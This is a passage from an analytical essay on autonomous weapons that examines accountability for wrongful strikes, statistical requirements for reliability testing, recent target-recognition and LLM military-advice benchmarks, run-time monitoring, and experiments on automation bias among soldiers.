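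Simpson and Müller think that reducing total deaths is not enough, because it also matters who bears the risk. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so 40 can be expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, and about 11 die. Simpson and Müller reject the policy with 11 deaths because it makes a minority less safe to benefit everyone else. They think autonomous weapons resemble a third policy, which removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. The attacking army's soldiers gain most, but the civilians on the other side also gain.

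This is a good answer if all of the other side's civilians become safer, but some may not. A munition that mistakes steel-plated buses for armoured vehicles could make most civilians safer but put the people who ride those buses at greater risk. Using it would then be the kind of policy that Simpson and Müller reject.

The risk to civilians also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose pilots would have attacked targets on the road 100 times and hit civilians twice. The munition hits civilians half as often per attack, but it is cheap and puts no pilot in danger, so the army launches 300 and hits civilians three times. Civilians on the road are now in more danger, even though the error rate has halved. Simpson and Müller's condition would rule this out, because it concerns the total risk to civilians. But a manufacturer's error rate doesn't show how often an army will use the weapon.

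They expected the condition to be easiest to meet in the air, underwater, in space and on nearly uninhabited land. They also thought it feasible that within a decade software would distinguish armoured vehicles from ordinary ones by their shape and heat. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow, a leading critic of autonomous weapons, considered it unlikely that using them against infantry in cities would be ethical in the foreseeable future. But he provisionally concluded that the objections he had reviewed so far did not rule out constrained uses against particular sorts of targets. He then looked for another basis for considering such weapons wrong.

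### Machine error and human error

Whether autonomous weapons endanger civilians less than soldiers do is a factual question. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons complied with humanitarian law better than soldiers ever could. He argued that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and stays calm, even though decades of psychological research show that bias, emotion and exhaustion badly distort decisions in combat.

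Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller does the reverse, comparing real soldiers with an idealised machine. They trace his figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects to a technology company's own material, and his claim of nearly 95 per cent certainty in detecting weapons to a manufacturer's promotional video for a scanner meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure comes from a battlefield, and even at face value, 94.78 per cent accuracy means the software gets about one object in 19 wrong.

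Schwarz and Renic also want the comparison to use machines as armed forces actually operate them. They note that a person using software from Project Maven, an American targeting programme, might approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a person to approve each attack.

They challenge the engineering argument most directly by arguing that unpredictability is not a fault. Software that works with probabilities will sometimes be wrong even when it functions properly, so they call error "a feature, not a bug". They accept that more data and better hardware will probably solve some present problems, but say others may remain. They call the belief that machines will one day behave better than people in battle "an article of faith".

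Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that autonomous weapons will inevitably make errors but doubts that this counts against them, since every weapon and every soldier has an error rate. He asks what the moral argument against the machines is if their unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than the predictable errors of soldiers. He would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and he places the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He concedes that autonomous weapons may take decades to meet this standard in close urban fighting, or may never meet it, but thinks they could soon meet it in the air and at sea.

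Heller also applies the criticism about poor data and unrealistic tests to human soldiers. No army can rehearse every situation with its recruits or give them a realistic fear of death in training. A machine can practise day and night, and it feels no fear that training would have to reproduce. Heller says his view is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, whereas his critics do not say what evidence would change their minds.

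Heller's argument about method is stronger. If a weapon would kill fewer civilians, a critic who refuses to make the comparison has to explain why the additional deaths are acceptable. But the comparison needs good figures for both weapons and humans. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), another reply to Heller, Marta Bo objects that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller points to laboratory studies of decision-making and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy, which are useful but do not show how often a pilot would have hit the bus.

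Machine errors can also be more uniform than human ones. A tired gunner who mistakes a bus for a tank makes one mistake, and the gunner beside him may notice it. If a software fault causes the mistake, every munition in the batch has the same fault, and a hundred of them may make the same mistake on the same day. Two forces with the same average error rate could therefore differ greatly in how much harm they do on their worst day.

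Heller's standard determines when an army may use a weapon, but not who answers for a wrongful strike. He asks whether it matters to a dead civilian what kind of error caused the death. Presumably it doesn't, but it may well matter to the civilian's family, who could at least demand that a pilot explain what he saw.

### The weapon, its user and its setting

Heller compares machines with soldiers in one kind of combat at a time, because a weapon may do well at sea and badly in a city. The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, argues that a weapon's reliability depends on its user as well as its setting, so the useful question is whether it is reliable for a particular task when a particular person uses it. A rifle that hardly ever jams in a temperate forest may jam more often in a swamp and more often still in a sandy desert. A trained marine who keeps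 the sand out can get better results in the desert than a novice would.

Wood's clearest example is the anti-radiation missile, which armies use against radar stations and jammers. It generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its search area and flies into it. Most such missiles cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one, so if a crew fires one into an area that contains both, it may well destroy the civilian transmitter. Wood says that the missile then "predictably misbehaves". It did what its designers said it would do, and the fault lies with the people who used it where they shouldn't have.

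The same is true of the munition that worked as designed on a road used by buses. Predictability makes accountability fairly straightforward in such cases, because the users knew, or should have known, the rule the weapon followed and could have kept the weapon away from civilians.

If Wood is right, a weapon's reliability depends on the army that uses it as well as on the manufacturer. A reliability figure from a trial describes how the munition performed with the trial crew, and a conscript with two days' training may get worse results. An army can also reduce errors without changing the machine, by training operators and restricting where they use it. Wood expects autonomous weapons to need more people than ordinary ones, including specialists to maintain the hardware, software and armaments. All these people affect the weapon's reliability, so after a strike investigators would have more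 people to question, and each of them could blame more colleagues.

The missile is an easy case because its rule fits into one sentence. A munition trained on a million images to recognise armoured vehicles has no such rule for an operator to learn. Wood answers that people can rely on things they do not understand. Nobody knows exactly what goes on in an assault dog's mind, but the dog may still be highly reliable, and its handler can often predict what it will do.

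Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more cautious about weapons. If operators don't know what might confuse the software, they may be unable to set limits that would prevent mistakes. They also can't stop the munition once it is out of radio range. Developers may retrain the software every few weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. A dog handler gets to know the same dog over several years, but an operator may have to relearn how the weapon behaves after each update. An update could therefore lower the error rate while making the weapon less predictable to its operator.

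Wood and Rebera recommend training people's practical judgement because they doubt that technical solutions will be enough. Good judgement would probably stop an officer from sending the munition to a busy road. It would help much less with the steel-plated bus, because an officer cannot judge a weakness that nobody has discovered.

### Rarer errors and more predictable errors

The engineering argument combines the claim that better engineering makes wrongful strikes rarer with the claim that it makes a weapon's behaviour predictable enough for users to answer for it. Arkin, Heller, and Simpson and Müller mainly support the first claim, while Wood's missile illustrates the second. One claim can be true without the other, as a simple numerical example shows.

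Suppose an army launches 10,000 munitions during a war and 1 in 100 makes a wrongful strike, for a total of 100 wrongful strikes. Engineers then improve the software until the rate is 1 in 10,000, so the army can expect only one. If each wrongful strike kills 20 people, the expected number of deaths falls from 2,000 to 20. Any objection to the engineering argument has to be weighed against this large benefit. The benefit shrinks, however, if the army launches more munitions because they have become safer. With ten times as many launches, expected deaths fall only to 200.

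Someone still needs to answer for any wrongful strike that happens after the error rate falls, and it may then be harder to hold the commander responsible. Suppose she launches 50 munitions whose errors are independent. At the old error rate, the chance of at least one wrongful strike was about 40 per cent, and an inquiry could reasonably ask what made the attack worth that risk. At the new rate, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. Most people would think it reasonable to go ahead, so she has a much better excuse if a munition does hit a bus.

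Engineers also tend to remove the errors for which it is easiest to blame someone. They fix the seals that leak and the mistakes that show up in trials, so the errors that remain are more likely to be like the steel-plated bus. Suppose somebody was clearly careless in half of the original 100 strikes, and nobody was to blame for the other 50. After the improvements there is one strike, for which nobody is to blame. The share of wrongful strikes without a culprit has risen from half to all of them, while their number has fallen from 50 to one. Whether better machines widen the accountability gap, as critics say, or narrow it, as defenders say, therefore depends on whether the gap is measured by the share or the number.

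The number seems more important, since it represents families who get no answer. But in the calculation, the number fell because strikes were prevented, and it was no easier to find someone to answer for the strikes that still happened.

Suppose two munitions each make one wrongful strike in 10,000 launches. One makes its errors at random, as far as anyone can tell. The other makes them only on roads where steel-plated buses run. Ten of the 10,000 launches are on such roads, and one in ten of those ends in a wrongful strike. The two munitions are equally reliable overall, but with the second, a commander who knows about the buses can cancel the ten launches and eliminate the risk. Or she can go ahead, knowing that each launch has a one in ten chance of hitting a bus, and answer for it if that happens. With random errors, she can avoid the risk only by cancelling all 10,000.

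A weapon with a higher average error rate could even be the better choice. If a munition errs once in 100 launches, but only in snow, an army that never launches it in snow may have no wrongful strikes. To prevent the errors, a commander needs to know the conditions in which they occur, and she can't learn that from an average.

Making errors predictable is therefore more useful for accountability than lowering their average rate, but it is also harder. Engineers can lower the average by adding data, without knowing why it fell. To make errors predictable, they have to find the pattern, explain it to users and check that it still holds after each update. The army may not want to pay for this work, because an officer who knows about a pattern is easier to blame than one who doesn't. Even then, a known pattern shows only that someone could have prevented the strike. If the developers knew about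 the buses but their warning never reached the commander, the army still has to establish who failed to pass it on.

### Blame for a rare accident

Defenders of the engineering argument can accept all these calculations and still deny that the remaining strike is a problem. If the army met a strict standard, trained its operators and checked the road, and the munition still hit a bus, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Simpson and Müller argue that people cannot be blamed for failing to do what they were not required to do. Insisting on a culprit would then mean punishing an officer who did her job well.

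*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) points out that culpability is bad for the person who bears it, and that young soldiers now carry much of the moral burden of their country's wars. If reliable machines made the decisions, fewer young people would have to live with having killed the wrong person. On this view, some of what critics call an accountability gap is a benefit.

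The defenders are right that a rare accident may be nobody's fault. If a hospital loses one patient in 10,000 during a well-run operation, the surgeon is not necessarily to blame. But accountability involves more than blame. The hospital would still have to tell the family what happened, show its records to an inquiry and perhaps pay compensation. Simpson and Müller allow for this when they say the drug company may owe compensation for harm it was not wrong to risk. They also accept that the law might hold someone liable for every failure, if that gave armies a reason to be more careful.

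So the defence works only if someone can show that the accident was rare and that the army managed the risk well. The families of the passengers cannot show this themselves, because they cannot work out a munition's error rate from one strike, just as no one can work out how often a drug causes hallucinations from one patient. They would need the army's records of all the other launches and proof that the error rate was as low as the army claimed.

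## What testing and verification can show

An army might claim that its munition makes no more than one wrongful strike in 10,000 launches. Trials can support such a claim, but 1,000 would be far too few. A munition that only just met the standard would complete 1,000 trials without a wrongful strike about 90 per cent of the time, and one with ten times that rate of wrongful strikes would still do so about 37 per cent of the time.

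### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the munition makes a wrongful strike with probability p on each launch, independently of other launches. The probability of no wrongful strikes in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Testers often work to 95 per cent confidence, so after a perfect record, their upper bound on p is the value at which such a record would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Since e^(−np) falls to 0.05 when np is about 3, the bound is about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a wrongful strike.

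If one trial fails, the testers must calculate the probability of seeing at most one failure. That probability is e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 0.05 when np is about 4.74, so they now need about 47,000 trials. A second failure raises the number to about 63,000. The same ratios appear in *MIL-STD-690D*, a US military standard. Under it, a manufacturer who wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that a part fails no more than once in 100,000 hours must run such parts for a total of 299,375 hours with no failure, or 474,375 hours with one.

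Armed forces sometimes accept lower confidence. STAT COE (2013), a US military centre for test planning, describes a popular rule of thumb that allows one failure in a test lasting three times the target time between failures, which gives 80 per cent confidence. For the munition, the rule would require 30,000 launches with at most one wrongful strike, and a munition slightly worse than the standard would pass about one time in five.

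Live trials on this scale would use up 30,000 loitering munitions. Testers could instead fly one without a warhead or feed its software simulated video. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that developers may be able to test a complete system enough if they can automate the tests or have a simulation they can trust. But the results of simulated tests depend on how closely the simulation resembles the battlefield.

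*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 per cent confidence in a bound means that, if the failure rate were above it, a perfect record would have had at most a 5 per cent chance. This is easily mistaken for a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the bound. To claim that, testers need the Bayesian approach, in which they start with some view of how good the system is before the trials and revise it in light of the results. A cautious version requires only a partial view, such as being 80 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and assumes the worst about everything else.

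Suppose an army is already 90 per cent sure that its munition's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, because it has used a similar model for years. On the most pessimistic assumptions, the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 if the army is right and just over 1 in 10,000 if it is wrong. About 8,300 trials without a failure would then make the army 95 per cent sure that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. It would need far more trials without its earlier confidence, which may be hard to justify for software that nobody fully understands. Earlier versions of this method assumed a record with no failures, as for the protection system of a nuclear plant. Because AI systems do fail in operation, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to records that include failures.

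### The mix of vehicles on the road

Even accurate figures can mislead if the trials contained the wrong mix of vehicles. Suppose the munition's software correctly flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones. In a trial with 500 of each, it flags 475 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so about 99 per cent of the flagged vehicles are military.

Now suppose the army sends the munition to a road where only ten of the 1,000 vehicles are military. The software's two error rates are the same as before, so on average it flags 9.5 of the ten military vehicles and 9.9 of the 990 civilian ones. Only about 49 per cent of the vehicles it flags are military. To raise that figure to 99 per cent on this road, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 10,000. To establish that error rate, testers would need to show it about 30,000 civilian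 vehicles without a false alarm.

A munition may also examine many vehicles during one flight. Suppose 200 civilian vehicles pass below it in half an hour and no military ones appear. If it has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each vehicle, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87 per cent. At one in 10,000 per vehicle, it is about 2 per cent. An army buying the munition therefore needs to know whether the manufacturer's error rate is per vehicle or per launch.

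### Why trials differ from later use

These calculations assume that the trials resemble later use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several ways conditions can change. Changes in light or contrast may alter the images. The proportions of different objects may change, as in the example of the two roads. The right label for an object may change while its appearance stays the same, for instance if the enemy begins to move soldiers in ordinary buses. Or the wider situation may change, as when a destroyed bridge forces buses onto another road.

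*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a white paper critical of such weapons, includes among the changes new uniforms and the gradual transformation of a place during a long conflict. Colijn and Podar argue that testing cannot capture behaviour that nobody knows to look for. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of how often it happens. Wood's account of reliability implies that a change of crew can matter too.

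Errors that are rare in testing can become common in combat, because an enemy looks for weaknesses. Testers may find that the software mistakes a tank for a lorry once in 10,000 trials, when branches cover the turret. Once the enemy finds out, it may put branches on every tank. An enemy could also endanger civilians by disguising military vehicles as buses, because developers might then retrain the software to treat more buses as targets.

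Trials may also not be independent. Suppose testers launch 100 munitions a day for 300 days, and each day the weather makes either all the launches succeed or all of them fail. They have 30,000 results but only 300 independent ones, so a perfect record supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The loss is smaller when results are less closely linked. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to draw cautious conclusions without assuming independence, by allowing for the possibility that bad software passed every test because the results were linked. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies a similar approach to software that assessors treat as a black box. Neither method helps if the tests come from the wrong conditions.

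A flaw shared by a whole fleet can cause many wrongful strikes at once, even when the average error rate is low. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions a day for 100 days, with an average of one wrongful strike per 10,000 launches. If the errors are independent, it can expect about one wrongful strike, and there is almost no chance of ten. Now suppose instead that every munition fails in one rare kind of light, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any given day. The average is the same, but there is about a 99 per cent chance of no wrongful strikes and a 1 per cent chance of 100. Trials that did not include that kind of light would find no wrongful strikes.

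Test results describe the version tested, so they may not hold after a software update. At 100 trials a day, testing one version to the 1 in 10,000 standard takes 300 days, so a developer who retrains the software every few weeks would never finish. Some of the old evidence may carry over if the change is small, but even a small change in the code or training data can alter behaviour substantially. Lawyers who review a new weapon before an army adopts it face the same problem if they rely on test results for an older version.

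### Recent tests of target recognition

Published tests from 2025 and 2026 show how much these changes can matter. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested publicly available object detectors on military footage that could not have been in their training data. A European defence project had filmed people and vehicles, including tanks, in snowy Norway and rainy France. The detectors were scored on average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. The best detector scored 29.3 per cent under the more lenient of two scoring rules. Under the stricter rule, none scored above 10 per cent on small objects seen from the air.

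Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. One detector's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent on aerial views and fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent on ground views. An army that updated its software to fix one problem could therefore create another.

These low scores don't show that a purpose-built munition would do as badly. The detectors had no training on military images, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. Some detectors also lost marks for drawing a box around a tank that left out its gun barrel, which might not matter in combat. More importantly for the bus example, the test put civilian and military vehicles into a single class, so it didn't measure whether software could tell a bus from a tank.

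van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested the recognition of 18 types of military vehicle. They used CLIP models, which match pictures to written descriptions, and covered parts of the test images with simulated snow, rain and larger obstacles. Without special training, one model identified 55.6 per cent of clear images correctly. After the researchers trained only its final layer on military vehicles, it identified 84.0 per cent. But when simulated snow covered 30 per cent of each image, the specially trained version scored 43.1 per cent and the original 49.1 per cent. The better result on clear images would have been a poor guide for an army choosing software for winter.

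Training the whole model worked better. Accuracy on clear images rose to 93.3 per cent, and at every level of snow the model did at least about as well as the original. It still lost a larger share of its accuracy than the original as the snow increased, partly because its starting accuracy was higher. These results lend some support to the engineering argument, because a better training method removed most of the harm that a less demanding method had caused. However, van Woerden and colleagues ran each test only once, and grey dots on a photograph only approximate real snow.

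Larger models generally did better in both military studies, but this does not hold everywhere. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of software that finds landmines on the surface, the ranking of detectors changed when the surroundings changed, and larger versions did not consistently keep more of their accuracy. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (Silva, Remer and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for civilian vehicles, where switching to images from a different setting affected performance more than the choice of model did.

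Hostile conditions can also change the type of error. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested vision models against printed patterns designed to confuse them, first on images like those used to design the patterns and then on driving footage. InternVL3-2B, a small model that combines vision and language, failed in 57.7 per cent of cases on the first set, nearly always by missing the object. On the driving footage it failed in only 35.4 per cent, but usually by reporting something wrong. These errors rose from about 1 per cent of all cases to about 31 per cent, and software that receives only the model's output cannot detect them. More traditional detectors, which recognise a fixed list of objects, still mostly missed things. The type of error matters for a munition because reporting a bus as a tank can kill the passengers, while missing a tank usually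 wastes a flight.

### Large language models in military tasks

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are more likely to advise an officer than to steer a small munition. In the bus example, the commander might ask one whether to attack the road. If it gives different answers to the same question, she cannot predict its advice, and one satisfactory answer in a trial is weak evidence that the next will be satisfactory.

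*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying the country and the wording. Each model answered each prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, it could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of these prompts, with rates ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

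The researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows random variation, so their method may explain part of the inconsistency. A different setting might make the answers more uniform without making them better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. The scenarios had no correct answers. The study also had no human comparison, so it does not show whether officers would have answered more consistently than the models.

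Other studies found more stability. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), most models gave similar answers over repeated trials, including in a drone navigation task, though Grok 4 varied more. *The Prompt War* (2025) ran 128 short scenarios about military intervention 100 times each. The models' average answers differed widely, but the models largely agreed on which considerations mattered, and public support and the chance of victory were among the most important. The factors a model weighs may therefore be fairly predictable even when its final recommendation is much less so.

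An officer might ask an AI system the same question several times and trust the advice only if the answers agree. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives some support for this from non-military tasks. The AI agents were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time on tasks where their repeated runs followed similar steps, and 41 to 65 per cent where the runs varied a lot. But on the hardest tasks, where the officer most needs help, the pattern reversed for three of the four models, which makes agreement between runs least useful there.

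*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice from nine models respected humanitarian law, using 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945. Their scores for legal compliance ranged from 31.0 to 92.0 per cent. The lowest scores came from small models that can run on a laptop, which are the ones an army could most easily use where communications fail. When the researchers compressed the weakest of these further, its score fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent, so an approval based on the full version would not be valid for the compressed one. Even the strongest model gave worse tactical advice in cities (a quality score of 0.80) than in open country (0.94).

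The exact scores warrant some caution because the three AI models that judged the answers were also among the models tested, though they followed checklists written by military lawyers. A compliance score also measures only whether the advice is lawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) points out that the law's targeting duties apply to people, and a language model can neither obey nor break them. An officer who follows unlawful advice can't pass the duty to the software.

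### Proofs, monitors and limits

Testing samples a system's behaviour, while formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property in every case the model covers. For example, engineers might prove that the munition's control software never arms the warhead outside a set area or after a set time. Such a proof is stronger than 30,000 successful trials because it covers combinations of events that no tester thought to try.

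The proof still depends on what the engineers wrote down. They can define a boundary by its coordinates, but nobody can write an exact rule for which patterns of pixels show a civilian bus. They can sometimes prove that small changes to one image will not alter its label, but this does not show that the label is right. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of specialists, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) say that systems that follow explicit rules are often easier to verify than systems that learn from data, and that how to assure autonomous systems remains unresolved. They count the unpredictable physical environment among the main difficulties. A proof about the boundary also fails in practice if the enemy jams satellite navigation and the munition miscalculates its position.

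Run-time monitoring checks the system while it operates and can stop it when something looks wrong. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robotic arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the object in the right place, and added monitors to check them. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. Tests with physical hardware also exposed limitations in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation, which suggests that simulated flights may not adequately replace thousands of real ones.

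Monitors work best when the danger is easy to measure. Another project used one in a simulated warehouse to check the distance between a robot and a worker. A munition could similarly check whether its camera image was sharp. Detecting an unfamiliar object is harder. Software can compare each image with its training data and call off the attack if the difference is too great, but the steel-plated bus may look much like the armoured vehicles in that data. A stricter monitor would catch more strange buses but also call off more attacks on tanks under branches, so commanders might ask for a more permissive setting.

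A monitor also needs a safe action to trigger when it detects a problem. A drone for inspecting mines, another of the workshop's examples, retraces its path and lands. A munition with little fuel may have nowhere to land, so its designers must provide a way to disarm it and bring it down away from people.

Limits on area and duration do not depend on the munition recognising targets. If the navigation and the clock work, and the munition disarms itself in time, the army can say where and when a strike might happen. A munition with one warhead can also make only one strike. In the earlier example, with one false alarm per 10,000 civilian vehicles, cutting the flight from thirty minutes to six would cut the number of vehicles examined from 200 to 40 and the chance of a false alarm from 2 to 0.4 per cent. But the limits do not make the munition better at telling vehicles apart, and a bus can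 drive in a minute after someone has checked the area.

### The four causes of the bus strike

If a leaking seal fogged the camera, hardware trials in rain and cold might have exposed the weakness, and a monitor that checked image quality could have stopped that attack. Formal verification could establish that the control software always aborts when the monitor raises an alarm, but not that the monitor would detect the fog.

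Trials are most useful when the software mislabels ordinary buses in familiar conditions. They give the army an error rate, provided the testers include enough buses and report the results for buses separately. Monitoring helps less, because the image looks normal and the software may be confident in the wrong answer. Shorter flights over roads with fewer buses give the software fewer chances to make the mistake.

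The steel-plated bus is the hardest case. Ordinary trials cannot measure how the munition responds to a vehicle that nobody thought to include, though testers who deliberately look for strange vehicles might find something similar. A monitor for unfamiliar images offers some protection, but nobody can say how much without examples of what it will face. Limits on area and duration reduce the risk even though nobody knows about the weakness, because the munition then encounters fewer vehicles of every kind.

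A munition built to attack large vehicles with hot engines may hit a bus while working as designed. It may have passed every trial, and a proof may correctly show that it attacks only such vehicles. A monitor that checks it against the same design would find nothing wrong. The army could have prevented the strike by keeping the munition away from the road while buses were running, but someone would have had to find out when they ran.

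## Experiments and surveys on supervision, blame and public judgement

If the munition sends video back to an operator who can call off the dive, she may notice that the vehicle her software has labelled an armoured personnel carrier is a bus. A supervisor like her could catch errors that no trial revealed, and if she missed one, the victims' families would have someone to question. Experiments can test whether supervisors do catch such errors, and surveys can show whom the public would blame if they didn't.

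### Whether supervisors catch a machine's errors

A supervisor can fail by trusting the software too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). In algorithm aversion, people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was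 correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people know enough to trust the technology but not enough to recognise its limits.

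However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so the curve mainly shows how readily people deferred. Many participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little basis for overruling the software. When people who did badly in practice changed an answer on AI advice, the change was an improvement only about half the time for those with little AI background, and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most.

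Soldiers might be less likely to follow wrong AI advice. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier tasks, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. These appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. In trials with wrong advice, the probability of switching to a wrong answer, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

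The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing as when testing was incomplete. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing. This matters for the engineering argument because test results can help a supervisor only if she takes them into account.

Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of all trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates how much people distrusted the software. If the advice was right about half the time, participants kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten trials with correct advice, and many of those first answers were presumably already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

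The comparison also does not prove that military training caused the cadets' better results. Only 45 per cent of the invited cadets completed the survey, they were students rather than experienced officers, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier.

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a more realistic setting for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a decision-support system that armed forces use for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the expected harm to civilians was high. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation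 bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result shows whose information the participants preferred, but not whether they could spot a mistake. An officer who approves fewer of the software's proposals may be rejecting good ones as well as bad. An explanation that makes her approve more is an improvement only if the extra proposals are sound.

The participants may also have behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them, as a reader suggested in a comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study. The reader contrasted the study's findings with reports that Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, software that identifies suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably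 wrong. The experiment cannot resolve that dispute, because it did not observe operators at war.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets in Australia in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet watched 12 short clips, as if through the camera of a remote-controlled gun, and decided whether to shoot a stranger who appeared near friendly soldiers. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets chose correctly.

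Wrong labels did not mislead the cadets, which is reassuring, but correct labels did not noticeably help them either, and they needed help. In one set of clips the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that with the sharper footage the cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle, but shot him about 71 per cent of the time when he had a camera and posed no threat.

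Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may explain why the cadets ignored them. The experiment also had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

These studies suggest that soldiers do not automatically defer to software. But the participants made only a few decisions each, for a short time and without danger. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference in scale with a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. An operator who has already checked 49 targets that day may look less closely at the fiftieth. Kahn and colleagues also note that they could not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning. Such failures are a serious risk for someone who watches a munition for hours.

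### More accurate software and less alert supervisors

Improving the software may make the person supervising it less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked thousands of correct labels has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

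Suppose the munition's software mislabels one bus in 500 and its operator catches four out of five of these errors, so the munition hits one bus in 2,500. If engineers reduce the error rate to one in 2,000 but the operator stops checking, the munition hits more buses than before. If they reduce it to one in 10,000, the munition hits a quarter as many buses as it did originally, even without her checks.

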